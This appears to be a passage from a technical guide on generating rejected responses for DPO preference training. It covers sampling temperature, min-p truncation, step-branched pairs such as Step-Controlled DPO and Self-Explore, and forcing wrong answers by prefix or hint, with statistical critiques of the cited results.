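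Temperatures below 1.0 have little effect on the accuracy of most recent models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions for four open models, including Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-31B. The share of questions that received a complete answer changed by less than half a percentage point. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested temperatures from 0 to 1.0 on questions about long documents. The typical gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, but it reached 8.8 points for the small Llama 3.2 3B. Wu and colleagues found that the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B hardly changed even at 1.2.

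An average success rate that stays flat as the temperature rises can hide opposite changes on different questions. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 responses per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. If the model's answer at temperature 0 was right, its success rate started at 100% and fell steadily as the temperature rose. If it was wrong, the rate started at zero, rose to a peak and then fell.

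These patterns support raising the temperature only for questions the model has not yet answered incorrectly. Most of those questions follow the first pattern, in which the model makes more errors as the temperature rises. On questions that follow the second pattern, the model errs most reliably at low temperatures, and a moderate temperature is more useful for finding a correct answer to use as the chosen response.

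Wu and colleagues found that models solved different hard questions at different temperatures, and that spreading samples over many temperatures raised the share of questions solved by an average of 7.3 percentage points compared with 1,024 samples at 0.6. Orly and colleagues found that most of the advantage of mixing temperatures disappears if the developer tunes a single temperature to the number of samples. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) likewise found that higher temperatures can work better when more samples are drawn. All three studies tested ways to find right answers, so they are only indirect evidence on the best way to find wrong ones.

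### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Truncation methods such as top-p remove the least likely tokens before each draw. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an unfinished definition of a rainbow, in which the model has to fill in what is refracted, reflected and dispersed. At a temperature of 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% and "water" 0.1%. At a temperature of 3, these probabilities become 34.4% and 3.4%. A top-p of 0.9 still allows "water", because many tokens are now needed to reach 90%. Min-p at a fraction of 0.1 leaves only "light" and "sunlight".

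Min-p with a fraction $m$ keeps a token if its score is no more than $T\ln(1/m)$ below the favourite's. At the common setting of $m = 0.05$, the limit is just under 3.0 at a temperature of 1.0 and about 3.6 at 1.2. Option C, exactly 3 below the favourite, is excluded at 1.0 but survives at 1.2. The stray tokens in the earlier example, 10.75 below, would stay out until the temperature passed 3.5. A moderate temperature with min-p can therefore let in the missing option and still keep out the stray tokens.

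As with top-p, this works only if the software applies the temperature before truncating. The popular program llama.cpp truncates first by default, so no temperature can bring option C back.

In La Rosa's tests, truncation recovered much of the accuracy lost at high temperature. At a temperature of 1.3, Llama-3.1-8B got 7% of the MMLU-Pro questions right without truncation, 16% with a top-p of 0.95 and 40% with a min-p of 0.05. Its score without truncation at 0.7 was 48%. On models that kept their accuracy without truncation, adding it made no clear difference at 0.7 or 1.0. Truncation can still fail at much higher temperatures. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) reports that Llama-3-70B's accuracy with top-p fell from 74% at a temperature of 1 to zero at 10 on one set of maths questions.

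Truncation does not remove errors to which the model assigns substantial probability. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) examined the points in 100 correct maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B where the model was about to write a whole number. They replaced the most likely token with a sampled one, then let the model finish by choosing the most likely token at each step. In one problem, the model should have written that a pair of cleats cost 20 dollars. When "30" was sampled instead, the model continued with "30 − 20 = 10" and reached a total of 105 dollars instead of the correct 115. Some positions carried a high risk of this kind of error under both top-p and min-p.

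That is an argument for using truncation when building preference pairs. It removes the gibberish and leaves readable solutions with one bad number, which are much closer to the mistakes that DPO ought to correct. However, Troshin and colleagues were trying to prevent such errors and did not train a model on them.

### Raising the temperature from round to round

Some developers repeat the process, using each newly trained model to generate the pairs for the next round. As the model improves, it makes fewer errors, and a higher temperature can help to produce enough wrong answers. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, repeated the process with Llama-2-70B-Chat on the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. In each round, the current model wrote 30 solutions to every problem, and the researchers matched right solutions with wrong ones to make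 ten pairs per problem. Removing unsuitable examples left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. They also added a loss term that raises the probability of the chosen response.

| Round | Sampling temperature | Accuracy on GSM8K | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.6% | – |
| 1 | 0.8 | 73.1% | 17.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 78.0% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 81.1% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 81.6% | 0.5 |

Pang and colleagues raised the temperature, hoping to keep getting plenty of incorrect solutions. They had reason to worry about running short. If a model gets a problem right 98% of the time, 30 samples have only a 45% chance of including an error. But they did not also run rounds 3 and 4 at the earlier temperature of 0.8, so we can't tell from the results whether the change helped. The gains were already shrinking before the change and continued to shrink after it.

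Doubling the number of pairs in round 1 raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round with fresh samples from the improved model raised it to 78.0%. A developer with time for more sampling may therefore get better results by training first and then sampling again.

Tu and colleagues tested the effect of temperature. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. The temperature was 0.7 for the first three rounds, 1.0 for the next two and 1.2 after that. The model's average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 48.2% after six rounds. A second run kept the temperature at 0.7 throughout.

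| Round | Temperature in the rising schedule | Average score, fixed at 0.7 | Average score, rising schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 44.3% | 46.5% |
| 6 | 1.2 | 46.2% | 48.2% |
| 7 | 1.2 | 45.5% | 47.6% |

The rising schedule ended about 2 points ahead. Most of the improvement over the original model had come before the two runs diverged. The 2-point difference could easily be luck, because the average gives equal weight to all five benchmarks, although one has only 40 questions and another only 30. Four more correct answers on the 40-question test would raise the average by 2 points. By the method used earlier for the finance exams, the standard error of the average is about 2.3 points. The leads in rounds 5, 6 and 7 all come from the same pair of training runs, so they are not independent evidence.

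Even if the benefit is real, it may not come from better wrong answers. Tu and colleagues sampled the correct solutions at the higher temperature too, and they attribute the gain to more varied samples in general. To isolate the effect on rejected responses, they would have had to sample the chosen responses at the same temperature in both runs.

### Two temperatures in one pair

A developer can also sample the two responses in a pair at different temperatures. NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO*, a guide to the company's training software, has Nemotron 3 Nano answer each prompt once at a temperature of 0.9 and once at 0.3. The same model then judges the two responses, and the more helpful and correct one becomes the chosen response. The other becomes the rejected response, whichever temperature it was sampled at.

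Both temperatures are below 1.0, so the recipe is meant to produce two different responses rather than to force errors. NVIDIA advises widening the gap between the temperatures if the judge returns many ties or unexpected results. But the required output format allows only "A" or "B", so the judge has to pick a winner even when the responses are equally good. The higher-temperature response is always A, so a judge that tends to favour the first response will favour that one for a reason unrelated to quality. The guide gives no training results for the recipe.

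Letting a judge or an answer key assign the labels is much safer than treating every response sampled at a high temperature as the rejected one. High-temperature responses contain more unlikely tokens, so the rejected responses would differ from the chosen ones in this way across the whole dataset. The model could then reduce the loss just by becoming more confident. For example, multiplying all its scores by 1.25 has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.8. If the chosen token's score is 3 above the rejected token's, the gap becomes 3.75 and the margin grows by 0.75, although the model still prefers the same answers.

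The step-by-step sweep can introduce a milder version of this problem if the chosen responses come from the batch sampled at temperature 1.0 and the hardest-to-find errors come from the batch at 1.2. When the model writes both responses, the developer can avoid this by taking the chosen response from the same batch as the error. In the coat example, 79% of the answers at 1.2 are still correct, so there would be plenty of chosen responses available.

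## Starting the error partway through a correct solution

Even when both responses in a pair come from the same batch, the wrong one usually contains much correct work. A model may solve the first four steps of a problem correctly and make an error in the fifth, but DPO lowers the probability of all five. It also raises the probability of similar steps in chosen responses, so the harm partly averages out over many pairs. The two effects never cancel exactly because the model words these steps differently each time.

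A developer can avoid much of this by using the same correct steps, word for word, in both responses. The model starts from a correct solution, and the error begins partway through.

### How much of a wrong solution is sound

If SFT on wrong solutions makes a model better, those solutions must contain something of value. To test this, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, trained one copy of the Qwen2.5-14B base model on 19,000 solutions by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, all with wrong final answers. They trained a second copy on 19,000 correct solutions to the same problems. They tested both on two years of the AIME, an American maths competition, and also give scores for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the standard instruction-tuned version, for comparison.

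| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| SFT on wrong solutions only | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| SFT on correct solutions only | 52.8% | 39.4% |

Each test has only 30 questions, but gains of 32 and 21 points are unlikely to be due to chance. R1 is a much stronger model, though, so Qwen may have learned R1's general approach rather than any particular correct step.

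Wrong solutions from a weak teacher also help. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions with wrong answers from a teacher with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The student's average score on five benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 43.8%. Copying a stronger model can't explain this improvement, although reinforcement learning had already taught the small teacher to write long, orderly reasoning.

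Familiar wording may also matter. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that a small Gemma model learned more from a larger Gemma model's wrong solutions to MATH problems than from correct solutions written by people. The human solutions also worked better after a language model paraphrased them. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, three small models that started close to zero reached 16–21% after training on wrong solutions and 34–38% after training on correct ones.

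These experiments establish that wrong solutions contain something worth learning, but they don't measure how many of the steps are correct. Yang and colleagues estimated this more directly by dividing about 15,000 wrong solutions into steps and having two models judge each one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged steps containing 55% of the tokens to be correct, compared with 32% for a smaller model trained to grade mathematical steps. They agreed that steps containing 22% of the tokens were correct. They disagreed about 43% of the text, so the true share is uncertain, but it is clearly not negligible. Claude was also told to count a step as wrong if it merely carried an earlier mistake forward, so a more generous rule would give a higher share.

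In one of the solutions, the model adds up the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. It correctly finds 14 terms, from 105 to 196, but then calculates 105 + 196 as 299 instead of 301, which gives a total of 2,093. Later it adds the terms one by one and gets the right total, 2,107, but finally returns to 2,093. Ordinary DPO would lower the probability of the successful check as well as that of the addition error.

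### Step-Controlled DPO

Lu, Zhou and colleagues designed *Step-Controlled DPO* to create errors at a known point in a solution, so that no person or second model has to mark the steps.

1. Sample solutions at a temperature of 1 and keep one that reaches the right answer. Discard any that contain signs of trouble, such as the words "error" or "apologies".
2. Choose a step $k$ at random and delete everything after it.
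3. Let the model continue from there at a temperature of 1.1. Raise the temperature by 0.05 with each new step, up to 1.4.
4. Repeat until a continuation ends in a wrong answer. The kept steps and this continuation form the rejected response. The original solution is the chosen response.
5. Apply the DPO loss only to the steps after $k$.

The method assumes that a solution with the right answer has correct steps. Lu and colleagues checked 87 such solutions by hand and found errors in only 2 of 369 steps. Their problems had open numerical answers, so this finding does not carry over to multiple-choice questions.

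The paper's example problem is to find fifteen more than a quarter of 48. The solutions mix explanation with short pieces of Python code, which the software runs as the model writes.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Shared step | A quarter of 48 is 12. | A quarter of 48 is 12. |
| Next step, in words | Calculate fifteen more than the quarter of 48. | Add 15 to the result just obtained. |
| Next step, in code | 12 + 15 | 48 + 15 + 12 |
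| Answer | 27 | 75 |

The chosen and rejected solutions have the same first step, so training cannot lower that step's probability. The error in the rejected solution is a stray 48 in the second line of code.

The temperature rises slowly because a sudden jump produced garbled text. The first new steps are usually coherent, which gives each later step sensible text to build on. A continuation reaches the maximum of 1.4 only at its seventh new step, so short solutions never get near it. The developers found that this schedule produced less garbled text and more errors, but they give no figures for either.

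The fifth step of the procedure changes nothing under the standard loss, because the terms for a shared opening cancel. A developer who fed the complete solutions to ordinary DPO software would get the same gradient. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes a version of DPO that explicitly masks shared openings, and the same argument applies to it.

Masking does matter in the variant that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. The shared steps, written $f$, then leave behind the term

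$$h_\theta(f)\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)$$

Training raises the probability of the shared steps if the rejected solution is longer than the chosen one, and lowers it if the rejected solution is shorter. With 100 tokens in the chosen solution and 150 in the rejected one, each shared token gets a third of the weight of a token in the chosen solution's ending.

*TAB-PO* (2026) points out that the cancellation also prevents training from reinforcing the tokens before the first difference, even if the model is unsure of them. Lu and colleagues mixed their branched pairs with ordinary pairs of complete solutions, which can still teach the model how to begin.

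### How large the gains are

Lu and colleagues compared three kinds of DPO on three versions of Mistral-7B and on the larger InternLM2-20B. For the 7B models, the first run used about 12,000 ordinary pairs. The second added more ordinary pairs to reach about 30,000. The third reached the same total by adding about 18,000 branched pairs to the original 12,000. The second run is the fairer baseline for the third because the two use the same amount of data.

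The table's last column gives the gain needed for significance, using the same rule of thumb for paired comparisons as for the finance exams earlier. The calculation assumes the full test sets of 1,319 questions for GSM8K and 5,000 for MATH.

| Model | Test | SFT | DPO | DPO, equal data | With branched pairs | Gain over equal data | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, developers' own SFT | GSM8K | 76.8 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 80.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
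| | MATH | 43.2 | 45.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.7 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 81.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| | MATH | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 78.1 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 80.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| | MATH | 39.3 | 42.9 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| InternLM2-20B | GSM8K | 86.4 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| | MATH | 55.8 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

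Only two of the eight gains are statistically significant, and only the first model's 2.0-point gain on MATH is clear. The other, MathCoder's 2.2-point gain on MATH, is doubtful because adding ordinary pairs made that model worse, so the branched run was compared with a weakened baseline. The branched run leads the smaller DPO run by only 0.4 points.

The 20B model also led by 0.5, 1.0 and 4.4 points on three Chinese maths tests. The largest lead was on a test of only 250 questions, so it amounts to 11 more correct answers and is also not statistically significant.

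A real benefit of about a point seems likely, more because the results are consistent than because they are large. The branched run came first on every test for all four models. If the three DPO runs for each model had been equally good, this would have happened by luck only once in 81 times, even if a model's tests always agreed. However, each model had only one run of each kind, and the developers reported no error bars because repeated training would have cost too much.

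The comparison doesn't show that branching itself produced the benefit, because the branched pairs also used higher temperatures than the ordinary pairs. Separating the two effects would require a run with branches at a temperature of 1. The benefit may also be small for plain-text solutions, since MetaMath, the model that reasons in words without code, gained just 0.3 points on each test.

Lu and colleagues also coloured tokens by their log-ratios to see whether branching had taught the model where errors occur. In one solution, the model had misread "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4). The colours marked this mistake after training with branched pairs but not after ordinary DPO. According to the captions, darker tokens have higher rewards, which would mean that training had favoured the errors. The captions probably have the scale reversed, but five selected examples would be weak evidence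 in any case.

### Finding the step that ruins a solution

Self-Explore, by Hwang and colleagues, started with wrong solutions instead of correct ones. The model wrote these solutions at a temperature of 0.7. To find where each one went wrong, the model wrote four new completions from every step in turn. Hwang and colleagues called the first step from which all four failed the "first pit". The prompt was the question and the steps before the pit. The chosen response was a complete correct ending from that point, and the rejected response was the pit step alone.

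They left out the later steps, which can be logical in themselves. To test this choice, they trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on four kinds of pairs.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete correct solution | Complete wrong solution | 74.8% | 34.9% |
| Complete correct ending | Pit and everything after it | 75.9% | 36.8% |
| Next correct step only | Pit only | 75.7% | 35.8% |
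| Complete correct ending | Pit only | 78.5% | 37.7% |

The second row is the closest to Step-Controlled DPO, since both endings in each pair continue to a final answer. It improves on ordinary pairs by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 1.9 on MATH. Lu and colleagues, who used different models and placed the error differently, found similar average gains of 1.2 and 1.5 for their 7B models.

Rejecting only the pit brought the gains to 3.6 and 2.8 points, both significant by the same rule of thumb. But the ordinary pairs were a weak baseline, because Hwang and colleagues had matched each correct solution with the wrong solution whose text differed from it most, so the pairs contained as many irrelevant differences as possible. In the best-performing pairs, the chosen response was also a full ending and the rejected one a single step, so the chosen response was nearly always longer and the model could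 have learned to use length as a shortcut.

Four completions can make a usable step look hopeless. If a step is correct but the model reaches the right answer from it only 30% of the time, all four completions fail 24% of the time. When Hwang and colleagues used 32 completions, the average position of the pit on MATH moved from step 1.9 to step 3.1, so many of the original pits had not been dead ends. Yet accuracy did not improve. Mistral-7B scored 71.0% on GSM8K with four completions and 70.1% with 32. Hwang and colleagues suggest that steps from which a model rarely reaches the right answer are worth avoiding even if they are technically correct.

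Using GPT-4 to locate the errors and write the corrections did not help much either. With a smaller set of 5,800 pairs, Mistral-7B scored 69.1% on GSM8K this way, compared with 68.5% when it located its own errors and 66.6% with ordinary DPO on the same problems.

Training on self-generated pairs also made DeepSeek-Math's answers less varied. On MATH, Self-Explore gave the best results when the model answered once. With majority voting, a model trained only on its own correct solutions overtook it at 6 samples, and the original SFT model overtook it at 15. A developer who samples the trained model for another round of pairs will probably find fewer distinct errors.

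### Later versions of the idea

Some researchers leave the wrong solution unchanged and penalise its good steps less. *PIPA* (2025) describes a loss that leaves correct steps in wrong answers out of the gradient. Yang and colleagues replaced DPO with a method related to reinforcement learning and halved the penalty on steps that both of their judges had approved. Average accuracy on the two AIME tests was 63.3%, compared with 61.3% for the same method with a full penalty. Ordinary DPO on the same data scored 59.4%, slightly below the 60.1% the model had scored before training. However, the two-point gain from halving the penalty is little more than one question out of 60, and the method needs a strong outside model to judge the steps.

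In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues object that existing methods focus on the first error, which they rely on people or GPT-4 to find, and ignore the other steps. They train a reward model on the model's own solutions and use it to score every step. The objection about relying on people or GPT-4 does not apply to Step-Controlled DPO or Self-Explore, which need only an answer key.

Researchers have since applied branching to agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. *BranPO* (2026) uses good and bad endings that share a beginning in reinforcement learning, partly because repeating the beginning of a long task takes a lot of compute. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends building DPO pairs for a web-browsing agent from two attempts that reached the same page and then diverged. For example, if the task calls for high priority, the chosen action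 sets a field to "High" and the rejected action sets it to "Low". A shared page is easier to obtain than shared reasoning, because the agent can reach the same page by different routes.

### What branching leaves in the pair

Branching gives both responses the same topic, opening and notation, and usually the same format, but it does not control how they differ after the branch. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) uses DPO on pairs with shared openings to teach the model to stop sooner. The chosen response is the shortest ending that passes a check, and the rejected response is the model's original, longer ending. Pairs meant to teach correctness could accidentally have the same effect if wrong endings tended to be longer.

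Temperature is one such difference in Step-Controlled DPO, which samples the chosen ending at 1 and the rejected ending at 1.1 to 1.4. As with complete responses, a developer can remove this difference by sampling both endings at the same temperature. Near-identical endings can also cause likelihood displacement, which is a separate problem.

The error may also begin well after the branch. Suppose four steps remain and each has a 10% chance of introducing the first mistake. The mistake then comes in the first new step in only 29% of the endings that go wrong. In the other 71%, DPO also lowers the probability of at least one correct step. Raising the temperature during generation makes this more likely, because later steps become more error-prone than earlier ones. Even in the example about 48, the sentence just before the faulty code is correct, and DPO lowers its probability too. Running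 Self-Explore's search on the new ending would locate the mistake more precisely, but would require more sampling.

This method cannot produce some errors. Lu and colleagues always kept at least the first step, so their branched pairs contain no first-step mistakes, which are common. In Self-Explore, the average pit on MATH was at step 1.9, which is possible only if at least 14% of the pits were in the first step. The coat question has the same problem. If both responses begin by raising the price from £80 to £100, the model can easily take a quarter of the old price, subtract that £20 from £100 and arrive at option B, £80. It is much less likely to reach option C, £60, because the reasoning for that answer ignores the price rise.

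Branching also depends on the response giving its reasoning before its answer. If the answer comes first, any shared opening already contains it, so a developer who wants a particular wrong option has to force that option instead.

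## Forcing a chosen wrong answer and borrowing its reasoning

The developers of the finance recipe forced the model to give wrong answers that sampling had missed, and borrowed answer-first arguments to fill gaps in their reasoning-first pairs. Both methods use few resources, but a model defending an assigned answer may reason differently than when it makes its own mistakes.

### Why some wrong options never appear

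In the coat example, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, option C was rare but sampling could still produce it. On an easier question, the scores might be 8, 4 and 0. C then has a probability of 0.03% at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.12% at 1.2, so a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 9,100 or 2,400 samples, respectively. Hwang and colleagues had this problem on GSM8K, where the model answered some questions correctly in all 100 attempts. Forcing the model to choose C usually produces an argument for it within a few attempts.

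Forcing also changes which letters appear on the rejected side. Many models choose one letter more often than the others, whichever answer it labels. Suppose each letter is correct on a third of the questions, and when B is wrong, the model picks it in 70% of its mistakes. With one sampled error per question, B opens 47% of the rejected answer-first responses but only 33% of the chosen ones. DPO then makes B less likely on every question, including those where B is right. This partly corrects the model's bias, but the pairs don't change as the model improves, so the correction can go too far.

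If the answer key is balanced across three options and every wrong option gets one rejected response, each letter opens a third of the chosen responses and a third of the rejected ones. If B is correct on 40% of the questions, it opens 40% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones, so DPO trains the model to favour B. Shuffling the options before building the pairs solves this.

### Three ways to force an answer

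Suppose the developer wants an answer-first argument for option C, £60. A usable one would be "C. A 25% cut takes £20 off £80, which leaves £60."

| Method | What the developer does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Writes "C." as the start of the response and lets the model continue | The model corrects itself: "C. The price rises to £100 and then falls to £75, so the answer is actually A." |
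| Instruction | Tells the model to argue for C | The model hedges or mentions the task: "As requested, here is a case for C. It works if we ignore the price rise." |
| Hint | Adds a line to the question saying that an expert chose C | The model mentions the hint or rejects it: "The expert chose C, but the coat costs £75." |

The prefix method is the cleanest because the prompt stays the same. The probability of an answer-first response with letter $a$ and reasons $r$ is

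$$\pi(a, r \mid x) = \pi(a \mid x)\,\pi(r \mid x, a)$$

With forcing, the developer chooses the answer letter instead of sampling it, and the model still generates the reasons that follow. At the same temperature, the reasons after a forced C therefore come from the same distribution as the reasons after a sampled C. The developer gets the kind of argument that would otherwise have taken thousands of samples to produce. This holds only if the forced opening matches the model's usual one. If the model normally begins "The correct answer is C", a bare "C." may lead to an unusual continuation.

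The whole response is still very improbable, and pushing down such responses has its own risks. The model may also abandon the forced letter partway through. A script that reads only the first option would accept such a response as an argument for C, and DPO would then push down a correct calculation. The developer should discard any response that ends on a different option. A longer prefix, such as "C. The coat costs £60 because", makes a correction less likely but puts the same words into every forced response.

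An instruction can ask for a particular kind of mistake, such as leaving out the price rise. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives a simple template in which the model receives a question with its correct answer and must return an incorrect version of the answer, with a different conclusion and no further comment. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a more specific method, in which GPT-4o received a randomly chosen error type and wrote a slightly wrong response. The types included logical flaws and factual inaccuracies, but also wordiness and spelling errors, which a developer who wants to teach correctness should exclude. GPT-4o was not the model being trained, so these responses were not self-generated.

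The instruction to answer wrongly must not appear in the training prompt, or the model would mainly learn how to respond to that instruction. Responses can still contain traces of it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, asked a model for responses that deserved 10 out of 10 and for others that deserved a lower score, then trained on the pairs under the original prompt. Some outputs included phrases such as "here is a 10-score answer", which the researchers removed by pattern matching. If such phrases appeared only in the rejected responses, the model could learn to tell the responses apart by the phrases instead of by their quality.

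The model can still disagree with a misleading hint. Here too, the developer removes the hint from the prompt before training. *G-Zero* (2026) uses a helpful hint instead. The model writes one response with the hint and one without, and DPO under the plain prompt teaches it to answer as if it had the hint. When the rejected response was written with a misleading hint, DPO teaches the model not to answer as if it had that hint. This is only useful if the model makes similar mistakes without the hint.

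### Why forcing is hard in reasoning-first format

In reasoning-first format, the prefix method can't use the answer letter to steer the reasoning, because the letter comes after it. Once the model has written "A quarter of £100 is £25, which leaves £75", it is almost certain to answer A. The developer could replace A with C, but the rejected response would then consist of sound reasoning and one wrong letter, and DPO would make the sound reasoning less likely. The developer could instead write a faulty first step, but would have to invent a suitable one for every question.

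Hints and instructions can still work, because they come before the reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested three kinds of hint on three small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions in *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026). They told the model that an expert had chosen an option, presented the option as the model's own earlier answer, or put it in a tag marked as the correct choice. The model then had to write out its reasoning before giving a final answer.

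The models switched to the suggested option most often when it appeared as their own earlier answer, and least often when it appeared in a tag. They switched least on algebra word problems and much more often on commonsense questions. A developer who relies on hints will therefore get plenty of wrong reasoning on loosely defined questions and much less on calculations, where the model can check the suggestion.

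Responses that mention the hint are fairly easy to remove. For the expert and tag hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin dropped any response containing "hint", "expert" or "metadata". This filter caught nearly all the mentions that a second language model found in a subset of the responses.

The final sentence of a rejected solution can harm training even when the model reached the wrong answer by itself. When Hwang and colleagues kept the conclusion in the rejected solutions, performance fell significantly, and the trained model often gave final answers unrelated to its reasoning. They suspected that training on "The answer is X" in one response and "The answer is Y" in the other confused the model. They solved the problem by cutting the conclusion and the end-of-response token from every rejected solution.

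### Moving the argument in front of the answer

*THaLLE* calls forcing a specific wrong answer in this format "non-trivial" and borrows the reasoning instead. In the coat example, the developer removes the opening letter from the forced argument for C, places the argument under the reasoning-first prompt and adds "The answer is C." at the end.

| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| Forced, answer-first | C. £60 is correct because the shop cuts the price by 25%, which is £20. This confirms that the coat costs £60. |
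| Borrowed, reasoning-first | £60 is correct because the shop cuts the price by 25%, which is £20. This confirms that the coat costs £60. The answer is C. |
| Natural error, reasoning-first | The coat costs £80 and the shop takes 25% off. A quarter of £80 is £20, and 80 − 20 = 60. The answer is C. |

All three responses ignore the price rise, but the borrowed one justifies an answer instead of working one out. It gives the conclusion in its first word and uses phrases such as "is correct because" and "this confirms". It also leaves out the subtraction, because the reader of the original response already knew the result.

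None of this is a problem in the answer-first response, where the model wrote the argument after the letter. Once moved, the argument no longer fits its prompt because the letter it defends is gone. If thousands of rejected responses have these marks and the chosen ones don't, the model can learn to avoid the phrase "is correct because" without learning to notice the price rise.

Better editing could remove the marks, but the forced reasoning might still differ from a real mistake. The model writes it to support an answer chosen in advance, whereas a real mistake may begin with a slip in the working that leads to the wrong answer.

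### When models have already settled on an answer

How much this matters depends on whether the model's natural reasoning leads to its answer or only justifies an answer it has already chosen. If the model usually chooses first, its natural errors are also defences of a fixed answer, so forced arguments should resemble them.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a model's final answer to two-option questions from its internal activity just before the reasoning began. They measured the probe's performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a higher "yes" score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows their results for Gemma 2 9B.

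| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was least accurate on logical deduction, where reasoning improved the score most. Its AUC on that task was only 0.69 to 0.78 for the other four models. The models probably worked out many of these answers as they wrote.

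This suggests that borrowing is safer for knowledge questions than for calculations. In the question about the investor who paid into an account every year, a model that wrongly prefers the geometric mean might defend it in much the same way whether or not the developer forced that answer. In the coat question, a natural error is more likely to arise in the arithmetic. Datta and colleagues found that a small model's answer changed during its reasoning on about half of multiple-choice questions, which suggests that neither pattern holds for all questions.

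Cox and colleagues' results don't show that natural errors in particular are fixed in advance, because they predicted all answers together and most of them were correct. The evidence is also limited because their main experiments used models without special training in long reasoning.

They then did something close to forcing by shifting the model's internal activity towards the wrong answer while it wrote. When this changed the answer, the model sometimes invented a false premise, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", and reasoned from it correctly. In other cases it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. Some responses had both faults, more often on logical deduction. Forced arguments are likely to show a similar mixture. Those with an invented premise are coherent, but they teach the model about a false belief it may not hold. Arguments whose conclusion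 doesn't follow are much worse material because most of their text is correct.

Mirtaheri and Belkin found internal signs of forcing that were hard to see in the text. They compared answers that had changed to match a hint with answers that would have matched it anyway. A probe of the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning distinguished the two groups better than GPT-5-nano did from the full text. This points to a real difference between forced and natural reasoning, but the probe may partly have detected correctness. The answers that would have matched anyway were right as often as the model normally is, while most of the changed answers were probably wrong.

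On one model and one set of questions, they also tracked how accurately a probe could recover the hinted option during the reasoning. Accuracy was 99% at the start, fell to about the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. The middle of a forced argument may therefore look more natural than its opening and conclusion.

### What knowing the answer does to the tone

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how a reasoning model's writing changes when it can see a correct solution. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 100 maths problems that it usually got wrong, and counted its uses of ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

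| What the model could see | Average score | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A short solution without the thinking behind it | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response it had written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with the thinking | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model could see the full solution, its responses were one-seventh as long, and doubt words fell from 14 to about 5 per 1,000 tokens. But a short solution changed length and tone only slightly. A forced letter contains even less information, so it may not make a model's reasoning nearly as confident as the bottom row suggests. These experiments also used correct solutions, and it is harder to write a confident argument for something false.

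The tone can affect accuracy. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view, and its score on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 92% to 66%. Training on 800 correct responses written without help left it at 91%. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested tone more directly by telling models not to express doubt and then training them on 800 of their own correct solutions, and their reasoning performance still fell.

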